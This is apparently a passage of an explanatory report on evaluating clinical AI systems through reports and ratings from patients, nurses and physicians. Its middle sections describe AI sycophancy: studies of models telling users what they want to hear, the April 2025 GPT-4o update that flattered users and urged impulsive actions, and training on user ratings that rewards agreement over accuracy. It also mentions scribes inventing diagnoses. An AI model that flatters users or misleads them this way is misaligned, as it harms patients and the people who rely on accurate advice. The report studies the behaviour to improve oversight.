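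The same hospital system also sent an open-ended survey to users of several scribes, and 279 physicians replied. Some gave praise that rarely appears in comments on individual notes, for example that the scribe prevented the typing mistakes they would make when taking notes while listening. Others described diagnoses and examination findings that the scribes had invented. The survey gives a more balanced picture of the scribes, but a comment attached to a particular note is much easier to investigate.

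### Finding patterns across reports

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general design for such systems. Anyone affected by a specific AI system can report a bad experience. An administrator combines the reports as they come in and decides in advance which kinds of pattern will lead to action. For a scribe, the administrator could be the vendor, the hospital or an outside body such as a regulator. A vendor can change the software but may ignore what it finds. A hospital can't change the software, but it can tell its clinicians when not to rely on it. An outside body can apply public or legal pressure, but it has little information beyond the reports and may struggle to get funding.

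Dai, Raji and colleagues take as their model the US system for reporting harm after vaccination, in which analysts look for problems that follow a particular vaccine unusually often. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Later analysis of the reports helped to show that the raised risk was concentrated in younger men. The researchers argue that breaking the reports down by age and sex from the start would have confirmed this sooner. By contrast, the US consumer finance regulator passes each complaint to the bank, which has to answer it. Customers get replies, but the researchers know of no enforcement or new law that came from analysing the complaints together.

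Comparing groups avoids part of the problem with p. Suppose 10% of a scribe's encounters involve an interpreter, and ten of 30 reports about wrong transcription come from those encounters. If the scribe did equally well with and without interpreters, the hospital would expect three, and the probability of ten or more would be about one in 2,200. The hospital doesn't need to know what share of errors people report, as long as that share is the same in both kinds of encounter.

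Clinicians may not report errors at the same rate with and without an interpreter. If they are twice as likely to report an error when an interpreter is present, perhaps because they are already worried about misunderstandings, the expected share of reports involving an interpreter rises from 10% to 18%. Ten or more out of 30 would then happen by chance about 3% of the time, which is still suspicious, but much less so. An earlier method by some of the same researchers, designed to find groups of people whom a system harms more than others, sets a limit in advance on how much reporting rates could differ between groups. It also uses a sequential test, which keeps the overall risk of a false alarm fixed however often the analyst checks the data. An ordinary test rerun every week would eventually find a pattern by chance.

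Dai, Raji and colleagues write in the June 2026 revision of their paper that they know of no such mechanism in mainstream use for AI. Public databases of AI incidents exist, but they mostly collect news stories about any AI system, so they can't be used to tell how one product behaves. Hospitals may not even have the first step in place, which is a clear way for nurses to report a suspected malfunction without fear of professional repercussions. The *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, a review of AI in bedside nursing, recommends that managers provide one.

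### The chance that anybody reports a fault

Suppose 40 people encounter a fault in an AI system, and each independently has a 5% chance of both noticing and reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.95^40, or about 13%. The chance of at least one report is about 87%, even though on average 38 of the 40 people don't report it.

This result depends heavily on people reporting independently. In every row of the next table, each person still has a 5% chance of reporting, and the average number of reports is still two.

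| How the 40 people report | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|
| Independently | 87% |
| Half of all faults are invisible to everyone; for the rest, each person has a 10% chance | 49% |
| Eight teams of five, each of which reports together or not at all | 34% |
| All 40 report together or not at all | 5% |

The second row fits a fault such as a plausible but wrong dose, which looks right to anyone who doesn't have the original conversation. The third fits a ward where colleagues talk things over and either all complain or all decide that it isn't worth the trouble. Because reports depend on one another in these cases, some faults produce many reports and others produce none. People may also report less because they assume a colleague already has. If that lowered each person's chance of reporting from 5% to 1%, the chance of getting any report would fall to 33%, even if everyone acted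 independently.

Waiting for a pattern also means missing more faults. If 40 people independently encounter a fault, the chance of three or more reports is only 32%. Vanderbilt can wait for a third report before it escalates because somebody has already spoken to the doctor after the first and second. A hospital that did nothing about a scribe until the third report would miss most faults that only 40 people encounter.

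A single software fault can recur in thousands of notes, which gives people more chances to report it. In the San Francisco data, a fault in one note per 1,000 would have appeared about 50 times. If physicians reported 1.5% of such faults, the chance of at least one report would be 54%, and if they reported 0.5%, it would be 22%. But 415 of the 470 physicians never wrote a comment, so a fault that affected only their specialties could have recurred for 16 months without being reported. Inviting reports from the nurses and patients who deal with the same notes would help more than sending extra reminders to the 55 physicians who already comment, because nurses and patients might report faults that physicians don't.

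### Whether patients can report on autonomous AI

Morrell and colleagues doubt the value of patients' reports about autonomous AI, which diagnoses or treats without input from a clinician. They argue that the patient, as the only user of such a system, can't evaluate it as completely as a physician could. They also object that reports arrive only after a patient has received unsafe care, and that the FDA can take months to process them. They would instead have physicians oversee most autonomous AI somewhat as they oversee nurse practitioners, with the degree of oversight depending on the risk.

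A patient's report can be useful without a diagnosis, even though patients know less medicine than clinicians. In a comparable case from drug safety, *A patient-centred web-based adverse drug reaction reporting system* collected reports of side effects directly from patients in Germany. For drugs that reached the market from 2015 onwards, 45% of the reactions patients reported were not yet in the official product information. Some of those reactions probably had nothing to do with the drugs, and experts have to work out which. Without the patients' reports, the experts would have had fewer possible side effects to examine.

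Patients and doctors can also each miss problems that the other sees, so a hospital that relies on either group alone may have an incomplete list. *Outcomes of vaginal hysterectomy for uterovaginal prolapse* compared surgeons' and patients' accounts of recovery after 791 operations. The two accounts agreed in 73% of cases. In 15.7% the patient described a more complicated recovery than the surgeon did, and in 1.7% a less complicated one. Surgeons recorded 11 severe complications, but only six of those patients called theirs severe. Two reported no complication, although one had bled internally and the other had nerve damage.

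Physicians' greater knowledge helps little if they don't report what they notice, and most of them in San Francisco wrote no reports. The objection is hardest to answer for faults that patients can't notice. If an autonomous system reads a photograph of a diabetic patient's retina and wrongly clears it, the patient has no reason to complain until their sight gets worse. Somebody qualified has to look at the photograph again to catch the error sooner.

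## How an AI system can mislead the people who rate it

Patients also miss errors in answers they have read in full. This is partly because they have limited medical knowledge, but the way an AI system writes can also make its errors harder to notice and raise its ratings regardless of the quality of its advice. These distortions add to the effects of leniency and choice of raters, which already influence doctors' scores, and they affect patients, nurses and physicians to different degrees.

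### Fluent answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, an early language model, answer 150 questions that people had asked doctors on the website HealthTap. Four physicians judged the AI's answers and found 44% of them to be of low accuracy. In one experiment, 96 lay people rated a mixture of doctors' and AI answers without knowing who had written them.

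| Lay people's ratings | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share calling the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness, out of 5 | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Completeness and satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Tendency to follow the advice, out of 5 | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The low-accuracy answers did at least as well as the doctors' answers on every measure. Raters may have had some sense of accuracy, since they scored the accurate AI answers slightly higher, but they judged the low-accuracy answers valid 87% of the time. Some of those answers may have been doubtful rather than plainly wrong, because an answer could go into that group if three of the four physicians rated it "maybe". The participants were also only imagining themselves as patients. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3, but they write at least as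 fluently, so their remaining mistakes are probably no easier for a patient to spot.

The doctors' and the AI's answers did not differ detectably in length or standard readability scores, so something else must have appealed to the raters. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) compared one physician's answer with one ChatGPT answer for each of 65 questions from an online medical forum. Coders who didn't know the source scored the answers on 13 features. ChatGPT's answers contained more reassurance, more acknowledgement of the patient's feelings and a clearer structure. The largest difference was in how rushed the answers seemed, with the physicians' answers averaging 2.42 on a scale from 1 to 3 and ChatGPT's averaging 1.11.

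In an experiment where 1,454 American adults rated one answer each, ChatGPT's answers scored about one point higher out of five for empathy and nearly as much higher for the quality of the information. The higher information score may have been deserved, because ChatGPT's answers also contained more medical detail, but nobody in the experiment checked whether that detail was correct. A hospital that had only the ratings couldn't tell whether people were responding to the information or to the unhurried manner.

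In *Intention to Use Large Language Models Among Clinical Nurses in China*, a 2026 study based on 17 interviews, most participants' first concern was that a language model might "sound convincing while actually being wrong". Nurses in neonatal intensive care worried particularly about doses and decimal points. Nurses who know about this risk may still miss an error, because a sentence with a misplaced decimal point reads as smoothly as a correct one.

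### Answers that agree with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments on its effects, with 2,405 American adults. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which members of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

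Participants rated the quality of replies that agreed with them 9% to 15% higher, trusted them more and were keener to use the same source again. Agreement also left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. The other person might well have rated the advice differently, which is a reason to survey people affected by an AI system as well as its users.

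The experiments compared agreement with disapproval, so they don't show how a balanced reply would have scored. One of them helps separate the effect of agreement from that of tone, because rewriting the replies in a warm, chatty style made no clear difference to ratings of their quality. The high scores that Ruben and colleagues found may therefore be due more to the reassurance and detail in ChatGPT's answers than to a friendly tone.

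In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of one language model that differed only in their instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy first and remain respectful. On ordinary knowledge questions, all four versions scored between 53% and 54%. They then tested how often each version gave the correct answer after a user had repeatedly argued for a wrong one. In a separate study, 200 people each discussed policy topics, such as a four-day working week, with one version and rated it on five-point scales.

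| Version | Correct answers under pressure | Respect, compared with the objective version | Satisfaction, compared with the objective version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

These gaps are large compared with the standard deviation of doctors' patient scores in the GMC's trial, which was 0.12 points. Users also gave similar ratings to the version with no special instructions and the strongly sycophantic one, although the first was far more accurate under pressure. User satisfaction would have given a hospital almost no basis for choosing between those two.

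The accuracy figures and the ratings come from different tasks, so Naveed and Fain haven't shown that anyone preferred a wrong answer to a right one. Raters may also have scored the objective version lower because of how it expressed disagreement.

In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), ratings rose as replies went from critical to moderately supportive, then fell once the replies became openly sycophantic. Users may therefore penalize obvious flattery while still rewarding moderate flattery.

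### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, that flattered users. Users had approved of it in trials, but some expert testers had felt uneasy about it. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and the company is the only source for what its testers felt.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using feedback from users, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. One change added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

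Before the release, the model generally did well on the company's standard test sets. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users in A/B tests and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and their patterns of use. The results suggested that users liked the model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model to judge how it behaves. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the testers did not flag it in this version. Some were concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had to decide whether these impressions were enough reason to hold back an update that had good test results. It went ahead because users had responded well.

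OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Besides flattering people, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late that night, staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later described the decision to release the update as "the wrong call".

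OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and consider an early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback. In an earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had said that it focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

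The episode is good evidence against relying on average user ratings but weaker evidence for expert review. The testers who felt uneasy had talked to the model themselves, so they were more like a doctor's colleagues than reviewers scoring transcripts. OpenAI's formal test sets, which are closer to expert review, missed the problem. User feedback was also among the signals staff were watching when they recognised the fault after release. A concern flag might have helped by making someone investigate the testers' unease.

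### Training on the ratings

Training can also teach a model to agree with its users. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model write responses, scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. If the scores come from users, as with OpenAI's thumbs-up data, training strengthens whatever users reward, including agreement.

Suppose that a response's rating is Q + A, where Q is the part earned by quality and A is the part earned by agreement and charm. Let σ_Q and σ_A be the standard deviations of the two parts across the responses the model might write, and let ρ be the correlation between them. If training favours responses with higher ratings, the expected change in quality for each extra rating point is roughly:

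(σ_Q² + ρσ_Qσ_A) / (σ_Q² + σ_A² + 2ρσ_Qσ_A)

In this model, a rating is the sum of a response's quality and its agreement with the user. If the two vary equally and are uncorrelated, each extra rating point reflects, on average, half a point of quality and half a point of agreement. But when the user is mistaken, an accurate response has to disagree, which makes the correlation negative. If the correlation is −0.6 and agreement has twice the standard deviation of quality, quality falls by an average of 0.08 points for each extra rating point.

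The inputs are invented, but Cheng and colleagues think training on user satisfaction has probably already pushed models towards appeasement. A hospital whose vendor trains a chatbot on patients' ratings should therefore expect those ratings to improve, which wouldn't prove that the advice is better. The hospital needs a measure the vendor doesn't train on, such as clinicians' checks of a random sample of answers. If ratings rise over a year while the number of errors in the sample stays the same, the chatbot has probably only become more pleasing.

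### What people believe about the author

People rate an AI system higher when it is fluent and agrees with them, but they usually rate a text lower when told that an AI wrote it. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, gave 2,280 people the same written exchanges on subjects such as giving up smoking. They told some participants that the advice came from a physician, some that it came from an AI, and others that it came from a physician and an AI together.

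In the first of two experiments, participants rated the advice 0.28 standard deviations less reliable when they thought it came from an AI than when they thought it came from a physician. With a difference that size, a randomly chosen person in the "physician" group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person in the "AI" group about 58% of the time. Advice attributed to a physician and an AI together scored no better than advice attributed to an AI alone. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* summarises nine studies by Rubin and colleagues, which likewise found that identical messages of emotional support seemed more empathic when people thought a human had written them.

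An answer's text can affect raters' trust more than its stated author does. Ruben and colleagues varied both, telling some participants that a physician had written ChatGPT's answer and others that ChatGPT had written the physician's. ChatGPT's answers scored 0.82 points higher for trust whichever author was named, while naming a physician added only 0.36 points. But the researchers excluded participants who misremembered the stated author, and the groups told "chatbot" ended up about half the size of the others. Many people may not have noticed or believed that label, so the estimate of its effect is less reliable.

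People can give a reply a lower rating and still be influenced by it. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants gave lower scores to replies labelled as AI, but sycophantic replies influenced their judgement just as much under either label.

Professionals react to labels too. When six physicians rated Shekar and colleagues' answers without knowing the sources, they scored the AI's and the doctors' answers about equally. Three others who knew the sources scored the AI's answers lower for accuracy, strength and completeness. Nine physicians are too few to show how large the bias is. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, psychologists and psychotherapists couldn't tell AI advice from expert advice, but nearly 94% preferred whichever they believed an expert had written. They may have decided which advice was better first, and then guessed that it came from the expert.

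This bias is a serious problem when a hospital compares an AI system with its doctors. It should matter less when a hospital compares two AI products, because both are labeled as AI. Doctors might also get lower scores in their own multisource feedback just for telling patients that they use an AI scribe. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, a survey experiment with 1,276 adults, the average trust score for a physician was 3.88 when participants were told nothing about AI and 3.66 when they learned that the physician used it for administration.

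### Raters who believe the mistake

A nurse can report an AI system's mistake only after recognising it as one. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, tested how an algorithm affects nurses' judgement. They had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses rate their concern about each of ten past patients from 0 to 10. Participants always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an algorithm's estimate of the chance that the patient would soon need emergency care, annotations pointing to relevant data, both or neither.

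According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), more accurate AI predictions improved participants' performance by 50% to 60%, while the most misleading ones worsened it by more than 100%. Annotations highlighting data made little difference, even when the data did not support the prediction. Participants mostly followed the prediction, which the screen displayed as a solid red bar.

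Nobody asked the participants to rate the algorithm, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have praised it. But a nurse who trusts a reassuring prediction about a deteriorating patient sees no mistake to report. Experienced nurses may be harder to mislead than students, but 12 of them are too few to show whether this is true.

A small study of students suggests that people misled by an AI system also give it misleading ratings. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 beginners in machine learning used two chatbots to fix faulty models. One chatbot endorsed the students' misconceptions and the other corrected them. Students relied on unhelpful advice in about 47% of interactions with the first and 3% with the second, and they did significantly worse at the task with the first. Yet they rated the two equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they noticed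 no difference. A study this small could miss a modest gap in ratings, but these students had used both chatbots, which gave them a better basis for comparison than most nurses have with a hospital's AI system.

The effect on concern flags could be large. Suppose 15 nurses see the same mistake, and each has a 20% chance of flagging it if they recognise it. The chance of at least one flag is then 96%. If each nurse has an 80% chance of believing the mistake, each nurse's chance of flagging it falls to 4%, and the chance of at least one flag falls to 46%. If every nurse believes the mistake, none will flag it, however many nurses the hospital surveys.

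### Asking about facts instead of satisfaction

Asking raters what they saw or did should reduce some of these distortions. Reis and colleagues found that the AI label lowered ratings of reliability and empathy but not of how easy the advice was to understand. This is only a hint, because ease of understanding is still an opinion and none of these experiments directly compared factual questions with satisfaction questions. The questions in the next table are therefore suggestions for a hospital to test.

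| Rater group | Distortion with the most direct evidence | A factual question to ask | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Fluency, agreement and the AI label, mostly among lay people imagining themselves as patients | Did the answer question anything you had said or planned to do? | Whether the advice was correct |
| Nurses | Acceptance of misleading predictions, mostly among students | Did a patient whom the system rated as low risk need urgent care? | Mistakes with no visible result |
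| Physicians | The AI label, in a very small sample | What did you correct before signing the note? | Errors the physician did not notice |

Sycophancy looks like the easiest of these to reduce. Cheng and colleagues found that replies that agreed with the user were less likely to mention the other person in a dispute or consider that person's point of view. A user could report this omission even while thinking the reply was excellent. Asking whether the reply was objective would work less well, because in the preprint of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants mentioned objectivity about equally often whether or not the chatbot had agreed with them.

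The timing of a survey for nurses matters as much as its wording. A nurse surveyed at the end of a shift may still believe a false reassurance from the AI system, but a survey sent two days later can include a question about what happened to the patient. The hospital could also take the outcome from the patient's record instead of relying on the nurse's memory.

The simplest way to reduce the label effect in physicians' ratings is to hide the source of what they are rating. This works for a reviewer reading a sample of answers, but a doctor using an AI scribe already knows the source. Asking the doctor what they corrected makes their general opinion of AI less likely to affect the reply, and the hospital can check that reply by comparing the scribe's draft with the signed note.

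Fluency is hardest to deal with among patients, because those who don't know the right dose won't recognise a wrong one, whatever they are asked. They can still report that a pharmacist queried the prescription, and a reviewer can then check it.

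## Whether patients, nurses and expert reviewers agree about clinical AI

When patients and doctors rate the same AI system differently, one group may have noticed something the other missed. Some of the difference may also come from careless answers, or from asking the two groups different questions. Researchers can separate these explanations only if both groups rate the same conversations, and few studies have done this.

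### Two groups rate a visit-preparation chatbot

The largest study comes from Google Research. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American adults who wanted to prepare for a doctor's appointment to different chatbots in the Google Health app. All the chatbots ran on the same language model and wrote a summary for the visit. The control had brief instructions to answer health questions without giving medical advice. The visit-preparation agent, in a standard or a concise version, also had instructions to ask about the patient's situation, explain what to expect at the visit, give health information and suggest questions for the doctor. The analysis covers 866 conversations with 802 people.

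Patients rated 460 of the conversations immediately afterwards. Three primary care doctors reviewed 272 conversations, with one doctor per conversation, without knowing the study's design or which model was involved. They scored each step of the preparation from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of conversations rated favourably (4 or 5). On the doctors' measures, a conversation counted as favourable only if every step scored 4 or 5.

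| Raters | Measure | Control | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Medically safe | 96.4% | 93.7% |
| Doctors | Clinically appropriate | 91.6% | 93.7% |
| Doctors | Comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Doctors | Suited to the patient's health and goals | 90.4% | 98.9% |
| Patients | Felt prepared for the visit | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Patients | Knew what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |
| Patients | Could make the most of the visit | 69.6% | 81.4% |
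| Patients | Satisfied with the tool | 62.0% | 74.0% |
| Patients | Would use it again | 65.8% | 76.6% |

Doctors and patients both preferred the agent. Doctors found it more comprehensive and better suited to the patient, and patients rated it higher on all five questions. The small differences in safety and appropriateness could easily be due to chance.

Tan and colleagues then tested whether patients and doctors rated the same conversations highly. They correlated each of the five patient questions with each of the doctors' 17 ratings of individual steps. Nearly all the coefficients fell between −0.3 and 0.3, and none was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. This held for the control, the agent and both together. The researchers concluded that expert review and patients' own assessments "capture complementary dimensions" of such a system.

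Tan and colleagues tested whether correlations exceeded 0.30, their threshold for a moderate association, rather than whether they differed from zero, which is the usual test. If 200 conversations had ratings from both groups, which is plausible given the sizes of the two samples, a coefficient of 0.25 would be clearly different from zero but still be reported as "not significant". A coefficient would have to reach about 0.4 to be significantly above 0.30, even before the correction for multiple tests. The results are therefore evidence against strong correlations between the ratings, but are compatible with many weak ones.

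### How noise lowers a correlation

A weak correlation between ratings can also come from a much stronger one between the opinions behind them. If each group's ratings contain random error, the expected correlation is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one group's ratings × reliability of the other's)

Suppose patients' and doctors' real opinions of a conversation correlate at 0.5, one doctor's rating has a reliability of 0.4, and one patient's has a reliability of 0.5. The observed correlation is then 0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.5), or about 0.22, which is well inside the range Tan and colleagues found and below their threshold. With the same reliabilities, the true correlation would have to be 0.67 to produce an observed correlation of 0.30, and about 0.9 to produce one of 0.4.

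These reliabilities are assumptions, and the one for doctors may be too high. In Narayanswamy and colleagues' study, a single physician's score had a reliability of only 0.32 for relevance and 0.15 for harm. With a reliability of 0.5 for patients, even perfect agreement would appear as a correlation of 0.40 for relevance and 0.27 for harm. The physician figures also leave out consistent differences in how strictly physicians score. In Google's study each doctor read different conversations, so a strict doctor's low marks would look like differences between conversations and add more noise.

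In the Dutch hospital study of multisource feedback, groups of raters agreed only modestly about doctors. For the numbers of raters in that study, the same formula gives average scores with reliabilities of about 0.48 for peers, 0.70 for co-workers and 0.57 for patients.

| Dutch rater groups | Observed correlation | Estimate after removing noise |
|---|---|---|
| Peers and co-workers | 0.35 | 0.60 |
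| Peers and patients | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Co-workers and patients | 0.22 | 0.35 |

Correcting for noise shows considerably more agreement, but the corrected figures are still far below 1. The Dutch groups seem to have judged partly different things, in line with their different questionnaires. Nobody can make this correction for the visit-preparation chatbot, because no second doctor rated the same conversations. Having two or three doctors rate even 50 of them would have given a rough estimate of the doctors' reliability. The patients' reliability is harder to estimate because only one patient took part in each conversation.

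### When nearly every rating is high

Consistently high scores also limit correlations. The doctors gave every summary a 5 for safety, so the correlation between their safety ratings and the patients' answers could not be calculated. Other ratings varied, but often too little to allow a strong correlation.

In the agent's conversations, 74.0% of patients were satisfied. If each rating is counted as either favourable or unfavourable, the correlation between doctors' and patients' ratings could not exceed the figure in the last column, even if every conversation that a doctor marked down had also left the patient dissatisfied.

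| Doctors' rating of the agent | Favourable | Highest possible correlation with satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness of the questions about the patient's situation | 74.6% | 0.98 |
| Comprehensiveness of the suggested questions for the doctor | 89.0% | 0.59 |
| Comprehensiveness of what to expect at the visit | 94.8% | 0.40 |
| Safety of the health information | 98.3% | 0.22 |
| Fit between the suggested questions and the patient | 98.9% | 0.18 |

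The real limits were probably less severe, because the researchers used all five points of the scale and could distinguish a doctor's 4 from a 5. Still, almost every conversation in the study was safe, which makes a weak correlation between safety and satisfaction nearly inevitable. The correlation therefore doesn't show that patients would fail to notice a dangerous conversation.

The top row of the table is more informative. Doctors thought the agent had asked enough about the patient's situation in only three-quarters of conversations, so their ratings varied enough for a correlation with satisfaction to show up, but the study found no significant one. Noise could explain this, or patients and doctors may actually want different things at this step, because a doctor is likely to approve of thorough questioning that a patient finds tedious.

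### Whether the two views are complementary

Patients and experts can both prefer the agent overall and still disagree about individual conversations. The agent beat the control by about 17 percentage points on both comprehensiveness and patients' sense of being prepared. On its own, a difference of that size would produce a correlation of only about 0.03 between the two measures across the combined conversations, because most of the variation is between conversations with the same chatbot. Because noise averages out over many conversations, a hospital could find that patients and experts agree on which product to buy, even if neither group's ratings help predict the other's view of a particular conversation.

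The claim that the two views are complementary is plausible, but the correlations are weak evidence for it, because ratings full of random error would also be uncorrelated without being complementary. The two groups also answered different questions. Doctors judged whether the content was safe, appropriate and complete, while patients judged how prepared and satisfied they felt. Low correlations between answers to such different questions would be unsurprising even if both groups had seen the same faults.

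A follow-up survey two weeks later offers a better hint that patients can add something. Of the 46 people who had used the agent and since seen a clinician, 36 (78.3%) said the visit had matched the expectations discussed with the agent. The other ten gave neutral or negative answers. Doctors reading the transcripts had rated the agent's account of what to expect as safe every time and comprehensive 94.8% of the time. Patients can report what happened at the visit, while reviewers can judge only whether the agent's prediction was reasonable. The comparison is loose because the two groups answered different questions about partly different conversations. With only 46 people, the true share could also be anywhere from about 64% to 88%. And the agent may have correctly described a normal visit to a patient whose doctor then did something unusual.

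The expert review also left out conversations that patients may have had the most reason to complain about. Of the 866 conversations, 366 ended before covering everything the patient wanted, and the doctors reviewed only completed ones. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have given up because the chatbot repeated questions or ignored their concerns. Asking those people why they left would have been a more direct way to look for missed failures than any correlation.

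### Four views of AMIE

In a smaller study, people in four roles judged the same AI. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE, a chatbot that takes a medical history and suggests possible diagnoses. Patients at a Boston primary care clinic chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and the analysis covers the 98 who attended. A supervising physician watched each chat live and could stop it. The clinician who saw the patient received the transcript, and three physicians from a separate panel later rated the conversation.

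| Who judged AMIE | When | Their main criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Straight after the chat | Fewer than half thought it seemed honest and trustworthy, or that it would keep their information confidential |
| Supervising physicians | During the chat | They stopped no chats but stepped in with remarks on three, once to correct the date of an operation |
| Treating clinicians | After the appointment | In 44 surveys from clinicians who had read the chat, four called it somewhat unhelpful and one somewhat harmful |
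| Physicians on the panel | Later, from the transcript | They found the family history inadequate in four cases, the past medical history in two and the medication history in one |

The criticisms barely overlap, as one would expect if people in each role notice different things. But the groups also answered different questions, which may explain some of the difference. The panel couldn't say whether patients trusted the system with private information, and patients had no reason to know that a doctor would want more family history.

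Patients and the physician panel were asked four of the same questions, about whether AMIE understood the patient's concerns, addressed them, showed empathy and looked after the patient's welfare. The physicians gave higher ratings than the patients on all four, whereas patients in the GMC's trial rated doctors slightly more generously than colleagues did. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that physicians may have rated AMIE highly because they know how often ordinary history-taking is rushed or incomplete. Patients may also have been stricter because they knew what they had been trying to say. Even so, the patients' ratings may be too high, since they filled in the survey after the supervisor had answered questions and corrected any errors.

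Two groups' average ratings can differ even when their ratings are closely correlated. If every patient scored AMIE exactly one point below the panel, the averages would differ, but the two groups would agree perfectly about which conversations were better. Brodeur and colleagues connect their result with a 2020 meta-analysis that found little correlation between doctors' and patients' views of ordinary medical encounters. The gap between averages in their own study therefore can't confirm that finding for AI.

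The panel's results probably understate its members' concerns. For each case, the researchers used the median of the three physicians' ratings, so if one physician gave an unfavourable rating and the other two were satisfied, the median remained favourable. If each physician independently has a 20% chance of noticing a certain fault, the chance that at least one notices it is 49%, but the chance that at least two do, as needed to make the median unfavourable, is only 10%. Part of an apparent failure of expert review can therefore come from how researchers combine experts' scores.

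Treating clinicians were in a good position to judge AMIE because they met the patients and could compare the chat with what the patients told them. But they returned surveys for only 60 of the 98 patients, and in 16 of those they said they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary. The study therefore has no informed rating from the treating clinician for 54 patients.

### What nurses and patients rated in the OrthoPilot trial

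Neither Google study surveyed nurses as a separate group, although the treating clinicians in the AMIE study included a few nurse practitioners. Seventy-five nurses gave ratings in a much larger trial of OrthoPilot, an AI system that searches hospital records and medical literature and recommends diagnoses, treatment and rehabilitation for orthopaedic patients. *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 8,240 inpatients at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai to care with or without OrthoPilot. Physicians made all final decisions.

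| Raters | What they rated | Results without and with OrthoPilot |
|---|---|---|
| 7,824 patients | Satisfaction, communication and access to information | Positive ratings for adequate information rose from 56% to 66%; staff attitude and respect for patients' wishes did not clearly change |
| 75 nurses | Time spent on documentation, how burdensome it felt and response times to patients | Burden fell from 3.40 to 2.57; response times did not clearly change |
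| 42 physicians | Workload, including mental demand, frustration and their own performance | Mental demand fell from 65 to 49; performance rose from 59 to 66 |

Nearly 95% of patients responded, which is unusually high, and the random assignment makes the survey good evidence that OrthoPilot improved patients' experience of getting information. The survey is almost useless for finding faults, however, because the methods describe no question for any group about wrong or unsafe recommendations. A nurse who saw OrthoPilot propose an unsuitable order could report less paperwork but had no evident place on the questionnaire to mention the order. The closest question asked physicians about performance, but it concerned their own work, which doctors judge poorly.

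OrthoPilot probably made mistakes during the eight-month trial that could have been reported. In a separate study at the same hospital, 30 physicians worked through 1,870 complex cases with and without it. OrthoPilot raised the accuracy of their admission diagnoses from 65.7% to 77.8%, which still left more than a fifth wrong. The inpatients in the trial may have been easier to diagnose, but some mistakes were still very likely.

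Patients' average satisfaction could not have revealed such mistakes either. If serious errors had left 1% of the OrthoPilot group (about 41 patients) dissatisfied, better information for everyone else could easily have hidden the effect on the average. If a physician had spotted an error and rejected the recommendation, the patient would never have known. Li and colleagues would have learned more about faults from a record of which recommendations physicians rejected, and why, than from more satisfaction forms.

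The groups' answers also can't show whether nurses and patients agree, because the groups rated different things and the analysis doesn't match nurses' answers with those of the patients they cared for. All three groups reported benefits, but that is much weaker agreement than similar ratings of the same recommendation.

### Patients who never saw the note

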